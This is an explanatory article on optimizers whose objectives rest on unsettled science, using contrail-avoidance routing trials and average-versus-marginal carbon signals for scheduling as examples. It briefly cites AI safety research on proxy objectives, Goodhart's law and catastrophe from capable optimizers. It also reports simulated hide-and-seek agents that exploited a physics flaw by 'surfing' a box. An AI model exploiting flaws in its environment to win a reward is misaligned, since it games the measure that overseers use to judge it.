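# Optimizing toward objectives whose underlying science is still contested

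## What it means for an objective to rest on contested science

Many automated systems and institutions choose their actions by calculating a number. The science behind some of these numbers is contested, meaning that competent researchers disagree about how to define the quantity, how to measure it or what it causes, or that they expect to revise their present answer. Examples include the warming from aircraft condensation trails, the carbon emissions from electricity use and the state of biodiversity. A system that acts on such a quantity needs a value for it before researchers have settled the question.

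An *optimizer* is any process that selects actions by their score on an objective. It can be a trained model, a planning program or an institution applying a formula. The *objective* is the quantity that designers built the system to raise or lower. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) similarly divides almost any autonomous agent into a specified goal and an algorithm that computes the best behavior for it.

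People can seldom directly measure what they care about, so most objectives contain a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the real one. For example, test scores stand in for the quality of a school. Once the scores become targets, teachers may teach to the test, which makes the scores a worse measure of the education. *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (2023) lists similar failures in economics, academia, machine learning and ecology.

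### Contrail routing

When an airliner flies through cold, humid air, water vapor freezes around the soot in its exhaust and leaves a white trail, or contrail. If the air is humid enough, the trail can last for hours and spread into a thin cloud. The cloud traps heat rising from the Earth, and by day it also reflects sunlight back to space. On balance contrails warm the planet, though some cool it, and scientists don't know the size of the overall effect well. A flight planner can avoid forming the cloud by routing the aircraft a little higher or lower, but this burns slightly more fuel. The planner would be adding some carbon dioxide, whose effect is well understood, to prevent a cloud whose effect is uncertain.

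*Efficacy of Scalable Airline-led Contrail Avoidance* (Sankar, Dean and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial that American Airlines and Google ran on scheduled flights from the United States to Europe between January and May 2025. The software multiplied the forecast probability of a contrail by an estimate of the energy that contrails trap at that latitude, season and hour. It converted the result into tonnes of CO2 at 3.36 trillion joules per tonne, priced each tonne at $50, and searched for the flight path with the lowest total cost, including fuel, delays and overflight charges. The 112 flights that flew a contrail-avoidance plan as released formed 62 percent less observable contrail per kilometer than the control group and used about the same amount of fuel.

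The optimizer here is the path-finding program, and the objective is the total cost. The contrail term in that cost is a proxy, because it measures *radiative forcing*, the change that a gas, cloud or particle makes in the Earth's energy balance, whereas agreements such as the Paris Agreement set goals for surface temperature. *Estimating the Climate Efficacy of Contrail Cirrus on Surface Temperature* (Bickel, Ponater and colleagues, 2024) calls radiative forcing "only a proxy" for that temperature.

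### Four things that can be unsettled

The dispute may be about the **measurement**, as when satellites and simulations give different figures for the energy that contrails trap per kilometer of flight. In *Observational constraints on net radiative forcing confirm aviation contrail warming* (2026), Sonabend-W, Geraedts and colleagues compared satellite readings over the Americas with aircraft tracks, which they let drift with the wind for 12 hours. They found a net warming of 33.7 gigajoules per kilometer, with a 95 percent interval from 20.8 to 47.8. A widely used simulation gives 27.5 for the same flights. Both figures are positive, so it seems fairly clear that contrails cause warming on average, but the amount is still uncertain. For the global fleet, the National Academies' *Developing a Research Agenda on Contrails and Their Climate Impacts* (2025) gives an uncertainty of about 70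 percent either way.

The dispute may be about the **causal model**. For example, a unit of forcing from contrails may warm the surface only about a fifth as much as the same forcing from CO2. Bickel, Ponater and colleagues (2025), in *Contrail Cirrus Climate Impact*, estimated this ratio, called the *efficacy* of the forcing, at 0.21 after running a climate model with greatly scaled-up air traffic and then with added CO2. Their range of 0.10 to 0.32 covers only statistical noise, and they write that nobody can yet quantify the systematic error. Better satellite measurements of the forcing would not settle how much warming it causes. The efficacy matters because contrails have ranked as the largest part of aviation's climate impact when measured by forcing, but CO2 ranks first when measured by surface temperature, as Bickel (2025) pointed out.

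Researchers can also agree on the physics and disagree on the definition. For example, "CO2-equivalent" can refer to the forcing that builds up over a period (Global Warming Potential) or to the temperature change at the end of it (Global Temperature Potential). Neither measure applies directly to contrails, because both compare a kilogram of one emission with a kilogram of CO2. Several workarounds exist, but according to Sankar and colleagues, researchers are still working out which to use for which purpose. Climate scientists have changed a definition like this before. Their assessments used to compare gases and particles by instantaneous radiative forcing, but this turned out to be a poor predictor of warming for some of them, so the assessments switched to effective radiative forcing, which includes the atmosphere's quick adjustments.

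The last kind is a **value choice**, a part of the objective that no evidence can settle. One example is how much more warming in the next 20 years should count than warming spread over 100. A contrail's effect ends within hours, so its total is the same over either horizon, but the CO2 from the same flight traps heat for a century or more. A shorter horizon therefore gives contrails more weight relative to fuel. The National Academies call the timescale "a decision based on policy choices", and the usual 100 years dates from a time when climate researchers looked a century ahead.

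In working software, a single constant often combines scientific estimates with value judgments. The trial's 3.36 trillion joules per tonne includes a ratio of 0.42 between effective and ordinary forcing, which is a scientific estimate, and a horizon of 100 years, which is a choice. Research could revise the ratio, and if the efficacy of 0.21 were used instead, every contrail would score half as many tonnes. Even a perfect climate model could not settle the choice of horizon, though it could calculate the result for each horizon.

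Researchers have to resolve an unsettled fact, which may take time, while a value choice has to be made by someone with the authority to make it and the duty to defend it. A designer who treats the time horizon as a technical default has made a political decision without noticing, and one who puts the efficacy of contrails to a stakeholder vote has asked the wrong people. Definitions involve both facts and values, because the best metric depends partly on the physics and partly on the policy it is supposed to serve.

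### Two neighboring problems

An objective that rests on contested science is different from one that misstates what the designer wants, though the two are easy to confuse. King Midas misstated what he wanted when he asked that everything he touched turn to gold, and he starved. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this problem with a person who cares about several things, an objective that mentions only some of them, and limited resources. In their example, a content platform cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of its community, but rewards only the first two. Overall value rises at first, then falls as the optimizer takes resources away from whatever the objective leaves out. They prove that if the process converges, every omitted quantity ends at its minimum. In principle, the designer could have found this kind of error by thinking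 harder about what they wanted.

Cheating on a sound measure is a different problem. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) recounts an experiment in which two teams of simulated agents played hide-and-seek. The seekers learned to climb onto a box and "surf" it to the hiders' shelter, because the simulator let agents push themselves along even when they were off the ground. The reward for finding hiders was sound, and the flaw was in the simulated physics.

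In both of these stories an attentive observer can see that something has gone wrong, but an error that comes from contested science may leave no visible sign. The designer can state exactly what current science recommends, and the system can do what the designer asked, yet the result can still be wrong. The 0.42 in the American Airlines trial was the central estimate of a 2021 assessment that many researchers rely on. A journal accepted the paper with the 0.21 on January 14, 2025, one day before the trial began. No flight log could have revealed the difference between the two figures. The newer figure comes from a single climate model and does not refute the older one. The trial's main result stands either way, because the trial judged its success by the length of observed contrails. An airline that put the same planner into permanent use would have to decide what to do about the new figure.

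*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026), a theoretical paper on misspecified objectives, models an agent that has an accurate picture of its environment but a proxy objective that misstates the designer's preferences. With contrails, by contrast, the preference for less warming is clear enough. Any mistake would be in a belief about the atmosphere that the designers wrote into the objective, so asking them more carefully what they want would not uncover it.

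Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues observe in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) that future events can expose faults in a proxy, just as hard optimization can. They have ethical questions in mind, but a new climate simulation can also expose faults in a factual assumption.

### Why an optimizer is more exposed than a report

A report that estimates contrail warming can print the uncertainty beside the number, so readers can discount it. A route planner like the one in the trial multiplies by the same number and reroutes aircraft based on the result, without adjusting for the uncertainty.

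In Britain's Operation Blue Skies, air traffic controllers will use Google's forecasts across a whole block of North Atlantic airspace. About 10,000 flights should pass through during test periods over two winters, and hundreds of them will change altitude by up to 2,000 feet, according to ABC News' *The UK and Google test changes to flight paths* (2026). Random forecasting errors partly cancel over that many flights, but an error in a shared assumption does not, because it biases every decision in the same direction.

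Errors in the estimates for individual flights matter more to an optimizer than to a report on aviation's total effect. In the fleet total, overestimates for some flights offset underestimates for others. A planner needs an estimate for tonight's flight at a particular altitude, and it acts on the flights with the highest scores, which may be overestimates. Sankar and colleagues considered the existing estimates for single contrails "not yet well-validated", so they forecast mainly whether a contrail would form. They then weighted that forecast with an averaged map that gives higher values to the evening and night, when contrails are most likely to warm the climate.

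High scores are a poor place to have errors. Even when the errors are well behaved, the top-scoring option tends to be an overestimate, which decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows how much worse it can get, using a model in which a measure M equals the goal G plus a discrepancy ξ:

M = G + ξ

If the error ξ follows a normal distribution, the problem is mild. If it follows a power law, with extreme values more common than they are in the goal G, then the score M and G are negatively correlated among the top values of M, so a better score tends to go with a worse result. A designer would want to check against data whether contrail forecast errors follow such a power law before trusting the top of the ranking.

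The relationship between a proxy and the goal can also change outright at the extremes. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to extrapolating beyond one's data, and warns that the change is hard to anticipate because it can come suddenly as a system scales up.

More capable optimizers reach further into those extremes. Marklund and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, a sufficiently capable agent with virtually any fixed objective about outcomes causes a catastrophe, while random behavior is safe. For example, an untrained humanoid robot falls over and lies there, but a superintelligent one maximizing an arbitrary reward might rearrange the world. A planner that can shift an airliner by 2,000 feet is far from meeting those conditions, and its narrow range of action is a large part of why it is reasonable to run one on disputed science.

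A system optimizing a fixed objective can even discard evidence that the objective is wrong. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) gives the example of a system that scores materials by how well experiment agrees with simulation. It might throw out a material that does much worse in the laboratory than in the simulation, even though a scientist would use that very mismatch to repair the simulation.

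Some actions cannot be undone. If an airline burns extra fuel to avoid a contrail that turns out to matter little, the added CO2 stays in the atmosphere for a century or more, while the contrail would have been gone by morning. The damage in the American Airlines trial was probably slight, since fuel use on flights that followed the contrail plans differed from the control group's by 0.02 percent, well within the margin of error. A planner that gave contrails more weight might accept much longer detours. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend research on agents that prefer easily reversible actions, because irreversible ones reduce people's options.

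### The designer's tasks

A designer, or someone judging a design, first has to trace the objective back to the scientific assumptions it rests on, then test whether the dispute over them changes any decision. If it doesn't, the dispute can wait. Where researchers have no agreed definition, as with biodiversity, the designer has to pick one and say what it leaves out. The designer then has to choose a decision rule that is acceptable under several scientific accounts, and decide whether to measure more before acting. If the system is to act, the designer must decide how hard it may optimize and which experts it should follow when their consensus shifts. Someone also needs the means and the responsibility to revise the objective, because in past cases of lock-in, institutions or programs kept pursuing a target after the evidence for it had failed.

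## Tracing an objective back to its scientific assumptions: contrail warming

A designer can find the disputed assumptions in an objective by listing each step from what the system controls to what people care about. For each step, the designer notes the value the software uses, whether it comes from a measurement or a model, and how far other estimates differ from it. Steps missing from the software belong on the list too, because omitting a factor has the same effect as setting it to one.

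The flight planner in the American Airlines trial is a good example to practice on, because Sankar and colleagues published its constants. For each stretch of a route, the planner's contrail cost amounts to

cost = P × W × L × 0.42 ÷ (1.41 × 10¹² joules per tonne) × $50 per tonne

Here P is the forecast probability of a contrail, W is the average energy that contrails trap per meter at that place and time, and L is the length of the stretch in meters. The 1.41 trillion joules is roughly the heat that a tonne of CO2 traps over 100 years. Dividing it by 0.42 gives the trial's conversion factor of 3.36 trillion joules per tonne.

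| Link | Question | What the planner used |
|---|---|---|
| Humidity forecast | Will the air be cold and humid enough? | A European weather forecast, up to 24 hours ahead |
| Contrail formation | Will an observable contrail form? | A machine-learning forecast |
| Energy added | How much heat will it trap, minus the sunlight it reflects? | A simulated average for the hour, latitude and season |
| Adjustment of the atmosphere | How much of that forcing is left after clouds and air temperatures respond? | 0.42 |
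| Surface warming | How strongly does the remaining forcing warm the surface, compared with CO2? | No factor, which amounts to 1 |
| CO2-equivalence | How many tonnes of CO2 count as the same? | Heat trapped over 100 years |
| Price | What is it worth paying to avoid a tonne? | $50 |

### From humid air to a visible contrail

In fairly dry air, a contrail's ice soon disappears, so the trail stays narrow and has almost no effect on the climate. The contrails that matter for the climate form where the relative humidity measured against ice exceeds 100 percent. There the crystals last and grow, and the trail can spread into a cloud that looks like natural cirrus, the thin, high ice cloud. The review *Formation and radiative forcing of contrail cirrus* explains that the two clouds differ slightly because exhaust produces more and smaller crystals than form naturally.

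Weather models are poor at predicting exactly where these humid regions are. *Impact of Forecast Stability on Navigational Contrail Avoidance* (Dean, Abbott and colleagues, 2025) compared forecasts with a later reconstruction of the same weather, using a score that is 0 for guessing and 1 for a perfect match. A forecast that finds half of the humid regions, and is right half the time when it predicts one, scores about a third. The study's forecasts scored around 0.4 at short notice, and the score fell by about 0.1 for each extra day of lead time. The reconstruction itself agreed about as poorly with humidity readings from airliners.

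This score understates how useful the forecasts are to a flight planner. A forecast that places a humid region slightly off its true position loses points both where the region is missing and where it wrongly appears. Dean and colleagues found that most of these displacements were small, so they made their optimizer hold each altitude for a minimum time so that it would also avoid the area around a predicted contrail. Plans based on forecasts 8 to 24 hours ahead then cut the simulated energy from contrails by 80 to 90 percent, while using less than 0.4 percent more fuel. However, the researchers judged these plans against the reconstruction, so the result shows that forecasts are consistent enough to plan with, but not how well the plans would work in the real atmosphere.

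The trial's forecast also started from predicted weather, but it used a machine-learning model trained on satellite images to identify which conditions produce visible contrails. Training on these observations can correct some of the weather model's errors.

### What the trial measured

The trial covered 28 pairs of cities. Every two or three weeks, the researchers randomly assigned each pair to treatment or control, with equal odds. They left out any flight whose ordinary plan had a forecast contrail impact below 10 tonnes of CO2-equivalent. For the remaining treatment flights, the software drew up an extra plan that took contrails into account, and the airline's dispatcher chose which plan to release. Dispatchers took part voluntarily and released the contrail plan for 190 of the 1,232 eligible flights. Of those flights, 112 followed it closely.

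After the trial, an algorithm searched images from a weather satellite for contrails. It matched them to flights by calculating where the wind would have carried each flight's exhaust. Contrails covered 5.9 percent of the distance flown in the control group and 5.3 percent in the treatment group. After adjusting for aircraft type, the researchers estimated a reduction of 11.6 percent, with a 95 percent interval from 2.1 to 20.3 percent. For the 112 flights that followed the plan, the reduction was 62 percent.

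The smaller figure is more reliable because routes were assigned to each group at random, whereas dispatchers and pilots determined which flights ended up among the 112. Dispatchers said they used fewer contrail plans when they were busy, and the storms that make them busy may also affect contrails. To check for this, Sankar and colleagues compared each of the 112 flights with an ordinary plan for the same flight. The forecast contrail length was 49 percent lower than on the ordinary plan, so avoidance probably explains most of the 62 percent.

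These results are for contrail length. The trial only estimated warming, by multiplying the observed length by the simulated average energy. During open peer review in 2026, one referee called the warming results "more or less random", because the actual weather has the largest influence on how much a contrail warms. Sankar and colleagues replied that they counted warming only where the satellite had seen a contrail. They also added another estimate, made by simulating each observed contrail under ten versions of the day's weather. For the 112 flights, the estimated reduction in warming is 69.3 percent with the original method and 83.0 percent with the new one. The choice of method doesn't affect the reduction in contrail length, which is 62.0 percent.

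Even the contrail measurement is incomplete. Sankar and colleagues cite a comparison in which the satellite's nearest image showed only 42 percent of the contrail length visible in a higher-resolution satellite's image. The missing contrails may matter little, since faint ones trap less heat. In a simulation they also cite, contrails that become visible at some point account for 97 percent of the outgoing heat that contrails trap in clear skies.

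### How the designers limited their exposure

The trial's designers tried to make its main result depend on as few uncertain assumptions as possible. They mainly targeted contrail formation, which a satellite can check. They chose eastbound flights, which cross the Atlantic mostly at night, when contrails almost certainly warm the climate. They set the forecast to zero east of 30 degrees west, in the middle of the Atlantic, because they verified the results with a satellite over the Americas.

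These limits make the trial's result easier to trust, but it provides little evidence about daytime flights, where the balance between warming and cooling is hardest to judge. Setting the forecast to zero over the eastern Atlantic also made the planner ignore contrails that form there. A detour that prevented a contrail in the west but caused one in the east would have counted as a success. There is no particular reason to think this happened often, but a permanent system would need a better way to represent a region where nobody can check the forecast.

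*Feasibility test of per-flight contrail avoidance in commercial aviation* reports an earlier, smaller randomized trial that also counted contrails, using manual inspection of satellite images. The treatment group had 63.6 percent fewer contrails, close to the 62 percent reduction among flights that followed the plan in the later trial.

The airline Amelia instead reported its result in tonnes of CO2-equivalent. It changed 59 of its more than 6,400 flights in 2025 and reported a net saving of 2,000 to 2,500 tonnes, according to FlightGlobal. That is about 34 to 42 tonnes per changed flight. A start-up analyzed the results, with spot checks by ground cameras, but cameras can check only whether a contrail formed, while the tonnage depends on every link in the chain down to the equivalence metric.

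More recently, Google and Cathay Pacific flew more than 80 flights on contrail-avoidance routes. Armada and Vogler (2026), in *Our new contrail avoidance trial in Asia-Pacific*, report that warming fell by roughly 40 percent, as estimated from satellite images. This isn't directly comparable with the American Airlines figure of 62 percent, which is a reduction in contrail length.

Operation Blue Skies, the British trial over the North Atlantic, may give a clearer answer. It will run on about 20 to 40 test days each winter, and Imperial College London and the University of Cambridge will independently verify its climate impact, according to the announcement *Operation Blue Skies*.

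### The energy a contrail adds

A contrail's net effect is hard to estimate because it is the difference between two larger effects. Using satellite data, Sonabend-W and colleagues estimated that contrails over the Americas trap 51.1 gigajoules of outgoing heat per kilometer flown and reflect 17.3 gigajoules of sunlight, for a net warming of 33.7 gigajoules. The standard simulation, CoCiP, gives 57.8 and 30.2 for the same flights. The satellite estimate is only 12 percent lower for trapped heat but 43 percent lower for reflected sunlight, so most of the dispute concerns daytime contrails. A planner that mainly reroutes night flights can largely avoid it.

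Nobody can observe the same sky with and without its aircraft, so the satellite figure is also partly a modeling result. The researchers had to adjust for weather and background clouds. When they tested their method by shuffling the traffic data at random, the estimated effect fell to about zero, as it should. When they added simulated contrails to real satellite data, the 95 percent intervals contained the correct answer each time. These tests make a gross error less likely, but the estimate covers only one region and the first 12 hours of a contrail's life.

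Another difficulty is that many contrails form inside existing clouds. *Most long-lived contrails form within cirrus clouds with uncertain climate impact* (Petzold, Khan and colleagues, 2025) bases that conclusion on extensive observations. Johannes Gutenberg University Mainz (2025), where one of the researchers works, put the share of long-lived contrails that form within cirrus at more than 80 percent. A new contrail should add warming in clear air or very thin cirrus, but in thicker cirrus it may add very little, or even cool, because the existing cloud already traps much of the heat.

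Seelig, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Quantification of the radiative forcing of contrails embedded in cirrus clouds*, examined about 40,000 cases in which a laser instrument in space observed cirrus less than 30 minutes after an aircraft had flown through it. The contrail had a warming effect in 83 percent of them. They estimate a worldwide forcing of about 5 milliwatts per square meter, roughly 10 percent of the usual estimate for line-shaped contrails. If both studies are right, most long-lived contrails cause only a small part of the warming. A planner that looks only for humid air might then burn fuel avoiding contrails that cause little warming, so it should also account for existing clouds.

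### From trapped heat to surface warming

The heat a contrail traps does not translate directly into surface warming, because the atmosphere responds to the contrail. Contrail ice uses up water vapor that would otherwise have gone into natural cirrus. Natural cirrus also traps heat, so having less of it cancels part of the contrail's effect. The planner's 0.42 represents this adjustment.

The remaining forcing may also warm the surface less than the same forcing from CO2. Bickel and colleagues tested both steps in one climate model. They multiplied projected air traffic for 2050 by 12, because the effect of realistic traffic would be lost in the model's natural variability. In a comparison run, they added 56 parts per million of CO2, enough to produce almost the same initial forcing. After the model reached a new balance, the surface had warmed by 0.192 °C in the contrail run and 0.916 °C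 in the CO2 run. The ratio between them is the efficacy of 0.21.

Comparing the contrail and CO2 runs also separates the two steps. Adjusted forcing was 66 percent of initial forcing in the contrail run and 121 percent in the CO2 run, so each unit of initial contrail forcing produced 55 percent as much adjusted forcing as a unit from CO2 (0.66 ÷ 1.21). Each unit of adjusted contrail forcing warmed the surface 38 percent as much as a unit from CO2. Contrails therefore caused 21 percent as much surface warming as CO2 per unit of initial forcing (0.55 × 0.38).

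The difference in surface warming comes mainly from clouds. When CO2 warmed the model, low clouds shrank and let in more sunlight, which warmed the surface further. The contrail run showed no clear sign of this. Contrails also warm the upper troposphere more than the air near the ground, and the model loses that heat to space more easily.

The estimate of 0.21 is best treated as provisional. Its range of 0.10 to 0.32 is about one standard deviation either way, so it is narrower than the usual 95 percent interval even before accounting for errors in the model. The model also warms by about 5 °C when CO2 doubles, which is at the top of the 2 to 5 °C range that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change considered very likely in 2021. If low clouds respond less to CO2 in reality than they do in the model, the efficacy of contrails would be higher than 0.21.

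The adjustment also depends on the climate model. Bickel and his colleagues had earlier put the same contrail scheme into a closely related model, where adjustment reduced the forcing to 37 percent instead of 66. Comparing each model's result with its own CO2 run narrows the gap to 42 versus 55 percent. Zhang, Van Weverberg and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of host climate model on contrail cirrus effective radiative forcing estimates*, similarly put one contrail scheme into an American and a British model. For 2018 traffic, they estimated an effective forcing of 60.1 milliwatts per square meter in the American model and 40.8 in the British one, after correcting the British model's unrealistically thin contrails. Contrails increased total cloud cover in the British model and reduced it in the American one. Uncertainty about how opaque contrails are could change the forcing estimate by a factor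 of eight, far more than the difference between the two models.

Bickel and colleagues also calculated how much these links change the effect of contrails relative to CO2, using 2018 figures from the assessment that supplied the 0.42. Contrail cirrus had 3.2 times the effect of aviation's CO2 when measured by ordinary forcing, 1.7 times by effective forcing, and 0.65 times by eventual surface warming.

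### Working one contrail through the chain

At 3.36 trillion joules per tonne, a contrail that the trial's planner scored at 10 tonnes would trap 33.6 trillion joules. Based on the control group's averages, that corresponds to a little over 200 kilometers of visible contrail. At $50 per tonne, the planner would add $500 to the cost of any route that produced the contrail.

Climate models have given several values for the efficacy of contrails. For young, line-shaped contrails, Ponater and colleagues found 0.59 in 2005, and Rap and colleagues found 0.31 in 2010. Bickel's 0.21 is for contrail cirrus, which includes the older, spread-out clouds. The table shows how the same contrail would score with each value.

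| Factor used | Tonnes for the same contrail | Cost at $50 per tonne | Energy needed to reach 10 tonnes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.59 | 14.0 | $702 | 23.9 trillion joules |
| 0.42 (the trial) | 10.0 | $500 | 33.6 trillion joules |
| 0.31 | 7.4 | $369 | 45.5 trillion joules |
| 0.21 | 5.0 | $250 | 67.2 trillion joules |

The 0.42 covers only the adjustment of the atmosphere, whereas the other three figures are efficacies, which cover the adjustment and the surface response together. Replacing 0.42 with 0.21 therefore adds the surface response, which the planner had left at 1. Multiplying the two figures would count the adjustment twice. A designer who wanted to keep the 0.42 could multiply it by the surface response of 0.38, which gives 0.16 and a score of 3.8 tonnes. However, this combines values from different models, and Bickel's results show that a model's adjustment can look quite different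 until someone compares it with the same model's response to CO2.

The statistical range matters as well. At 0.10 the contrail would score 2.4 tonnes, and at 0.32 it would score 7.6.

A lower factor would also change which flights the planner considers. The control group's observed contrails trapped about 40 trillion joules per flight on average, by the trial's estimate. A flight with that much forecast energy would pass the 10-tonne threshold at 0.42 but fail it at 0.31 or 0.21. The designers picked the threshold by looking at simulated plans for 95 earlier flights and filtering out those where the optimizer found little benefit. With a different factor, they would probably have picked a different threshold.

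Using a global factor in a calculation about one flight is also questionable. Bickel and colleagues advise against using it to correct the forcing at a particular place, because the adjustments and the surface response have their own geographical patterns. Yet they call it "indispensable" for assessing whether avoidance reduces warming overall across many flights. A planner needs the factor for the second purpose, since it must weigh contrails against fuel across the fleet. Applying the same factor to every contrail doesn't change their ranking, but it does change how much fuel the planner will burn to avoid them. One of the trial's referees raised a similar objection to the 0.42. Sankar and colleagues then removed the factor from their evaluation and reported the energy in joules, though the planner had already used it to choose routes.

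The last two links depend on choices that climate models can't settle. Researchers have compared nine ways of converting a contrail's warming into an equivalent amount of CO2, and using a different one would change the number of tonnes again. The price per tonne then limits what the planner will spend. At $50 per tonne, it would accept up to $500 of extra fuel and other costs to avoid the 10-tonne contrail. If jet fuel cost $700 a tonne, $500 would buy about 0.7 tonnes, which releases a little over 2 tonnes of CO2 when burned. That is less than both the 10 tonnes the planner assigned to the contrail and the 5 tonnes it would have assigned with an efficacy of 0.21.

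## Testing whether the dispute changes the decision

If the trial's planner used an efficacy of 0.21 instead of 0.42, it would score every contrail half as high, but it might still avoid most of the same contrails. A designer can check by swapping one disputed value for another and seeing whether the system's actions change. If they don't, the dispute affects only the benefit the system can report.

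In the simplest version of the test, the designer lists a fixed set of actions, scores each one under every measure that competent researchers defend, and checks whether the ranking changes from one measure to another. The scores may differ in size or even in units, because only their order affects the choice.

An optimizer searches for actions that score well on its own measure, and the measures may differ most on those actions, so a fixed list isn't enough. The designer should also run the optimizer under each measure in turn and score the actions it picks under the others.

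Let aᵢ be the action that the optimizer picks under measure i, and let Sⱼ(aᵢ) be the improvement over doing nothing, according to measure j. When i and j are the same, this improvement can't be negative, because the optimizer could have picked doing nothing. The informative cases are those where i and j differ, because a negative value there means that optimizing for measure i makes things worse according to measure j.

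### Nine metrics for the same detour

Borella, Boucher and colleagues (2024), in *The importance of an informed choice of CO2-equivalence metrics for contrail avoidance*, applied the fixed-action version to flights over the North Atlantic. They used nine CO2-equivalence metrics, which combine three definitions with time horizons (H) of 20, 50 and 100 years. If ΔF(t) is the radiative forcing t years after a flight and ΔT(t) is the change in global surface temperature that follows from it, the definitions are:

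- **Global warming potential (GWP):** the forcing added up over the whole horizon, or ∫ΔF(t)dt from 0 to H
- **Global temperature change potential (GTP):** the temperature change at the end of the horizon, or ΔT(H)
- **Average temperature response (ATR):** the temperature change averaged over the horizon, or (1/H)∫ΔT(t)dt from 0 to H

Dividing a contrail's result by the result for a tonne of CO2 gives its CO2-equivalent in tonnes.

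Under GWP, a longer horizon gives contrails less weight, because the total for CO2 keeps growing after the contrail has gone. The warming outlasts the contrail, because the ocean absorbs the heat and releases it over several decades. GTP counts only the temperature at the end of the horizon. Most of the contrail's warming has faded after 100 years, so the 100-year GTP gives contrails little weight.

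Borella and colleagues illustrate this with a typical flight that covers 2,450 kilometers of the North Atlantic, emits 53 tonnes of CO2 and forms a contrail of median strength. Over 20 years, the contrail counts for 1.4 to 1.8 times as much as the flight's CO2 under GWP and ATR. Over 100 years, it would count for only about a third as much, based on their efficacy of 0.37 and the American Airlines trial's figure of 1.41 trillion joules per tonne.

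Their data covered 477,923 flights from 2019, of which 260,854 formed lasting contrails in the CoCiP simulation. They compared each contrail-forming flight with an imaginary one that burned 1 percent more fuel and left no contrail, and used a simplified climate model to calculate the difference in warming. The table shows the share of these detours that would help the climate.

| Metric | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |
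|---|---|---|---|
| GWP | 75% | 74% | 73% |
| GTP | 72% | 70% | 69% |
| ATR | 76% | 75% | 74% |

Most detours help under all nine metrics, so the choice of metric rarely changes the decision, but it greatly changes the size of the benefit. Making all the detours would lower the warming from these flights by 28 percent in 2039 but by only 13 percent in 2119.

Borella and colleagues find that in about 10 percent of cases, there is a harm under the 100-year metrics but not under the 20-year metrics. With 1 percent extra fuel, the most and least favorable of the nine metrics differ by 18,652 flights, or 7 percent of those that formed contrails. These flights matter very little because their contrails are so weak. For the median flight, the metrics lead to different answers only when the contrail traps between 0.17 and 3.1 gigajoules per kilometer, far less than the median of 29.

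The harmful detours also add little warming in total. Under the 100-year GTP, the least favorable metric, 31 percent of detours do harm. Together they would add 0.1 millionths of a degree of warming, while the other 69 percent would prevent 2.0 millionths. A designer who only counted the disputed cases would overestimate the dispute's importance, so it is better to add up the effects of those cases.

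The same test works for inputs other than the metric, and some of these matter more. Under the 100-year GTP, the share of harmful detours rises from 20 percent with no extra fuel to 43 percent with 5 percent extra. Changing the efficacy affects the decision less. Even at an efficacy of 0.05, at least 75 percent of the helpful detours remain helpful, though the total benefit shrinks to about a tenth.

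This result has two limitations. First, all nine metrics use the same simulated contrails and reconstructed weather, which the researchers treated as exact, so an error in either would affect every column of the table. Second, forecasts can be wrong. The researchers cite a trial over the Netherlands in which no lasting contrail appeared in about half of the cases where forecasters had predicted one, and a detour around a contrail that would never have formed wastes fuel under any metric.

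The study also tested a yes-or-no choice with a fixed amount of extra fuel, but a real planner decides how much fuel to burn, and that amount does depend on the metric. A planner using a 20-year horizon would accept longer detours than one using the 100-year GTP, and some of the extra fuel would count as harm under the 100-year GTP. An airline would need to run its own planner under each metric to find out how much.

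### Average and marginal carbon intensity

Several companies and research groups have built software that delays some data center jobs, or runs them somewhere else, to use cleaner electricity. The software uses *carbon intensity*, the grams of CO2 emitted per kilowatt-hour, and there are two common ways to calculate it.

*Average* carbon intensity is the total emissions of a grid's power plants divided by the electricity they produce. *Marginal* carbon intensity is the change in emissions divided by the change in demand that caused it. It depends only on the plants that produce more when demand rises.

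In this example, a small grid has solar panels, a cheap coal plant that can produce up to 600 megawatt-hours per hour, and a more expensive gas plant that runs only when solar and coal can't meet demand. Customers use 1,000 megawatt-hours in each of the two hours shown.

| | Noon | Night |
|---|---|---|
| Solar (0 g/kWh) | 700 MWh | 0 MWh |
| Coal (900 g/kWh) | 300 MWh | 600 MWh |
| Gas (400 g/kWh) | 0 MWh | 400 MWh |
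| Average intensity | 270 g/kWh | 700 g/kWh |
| Marginal intensity | 900 g/kWh | 400 g/kWh |

At noon most of the electricity is solar, so the average emissions rate is low. But the panels are already producing all they can, so coal has to meet any extra demand. At night the coal plant is at its limit, so gas meets the extra demand.

Suppose a data center moves a job that needs 10 megawatt-hours from night to noon. This saves 4.3 tonnes of CO2 according to the average figures but adds 5 tonnes according to the marginal ones. The marginal figure is higher because the coal plant emits 9 tonnes more at noon, while the gas plant emits only 4 tonnes less at night. The marginal answer is correct in this invented grid because we know exactly which plant responds.

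Real grids often show the same conflict. In *On the Implications of Choosing Average versus Marginal Carbon Intensity Signals*, Sukprasert, Bashir and colleagues (2024) collected hourly average and marginal carbon intensities for 65 regions in 2022. The two were negatively correlated in 36 regions, and only about one region had a strong positive correlation.

They then ran the test with an optimizer, a scheduler that could delay one-hour jobs by up to 24 hours and had the carbon intensity of every hour in advance. They ran it with each signal, then used both signals to calculate each schedule's savings compared with starting every job immediately.

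| | Scored by average intensity | Scored by marginal intensity |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled by average intensity | 18% saved | Emissions rise |
| Scheduled by marginal intensity | Emissions rise | 11% saved |

A company that schedules and reports with the same signal would see a saving in either case, and would discover the problem only by calculating the other two cells. The 18 and 11 percent figures are also optimistic, because a real scheduler has to rely on forecasts.

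Moving jobs between regions gave a less worrying result. Savings were about 87 percent when the researchers scheduled and scored jobs with the same signal, whichever one they used, and scoring with the other signal gave a smaller saving instead of an increase. Some regions are probably so much cleaner than others that both signals reflect the difference. However, the scheduler could send a job to the cleanest region in the set, which a company with few data centers or strict limits on delay couldn't do.

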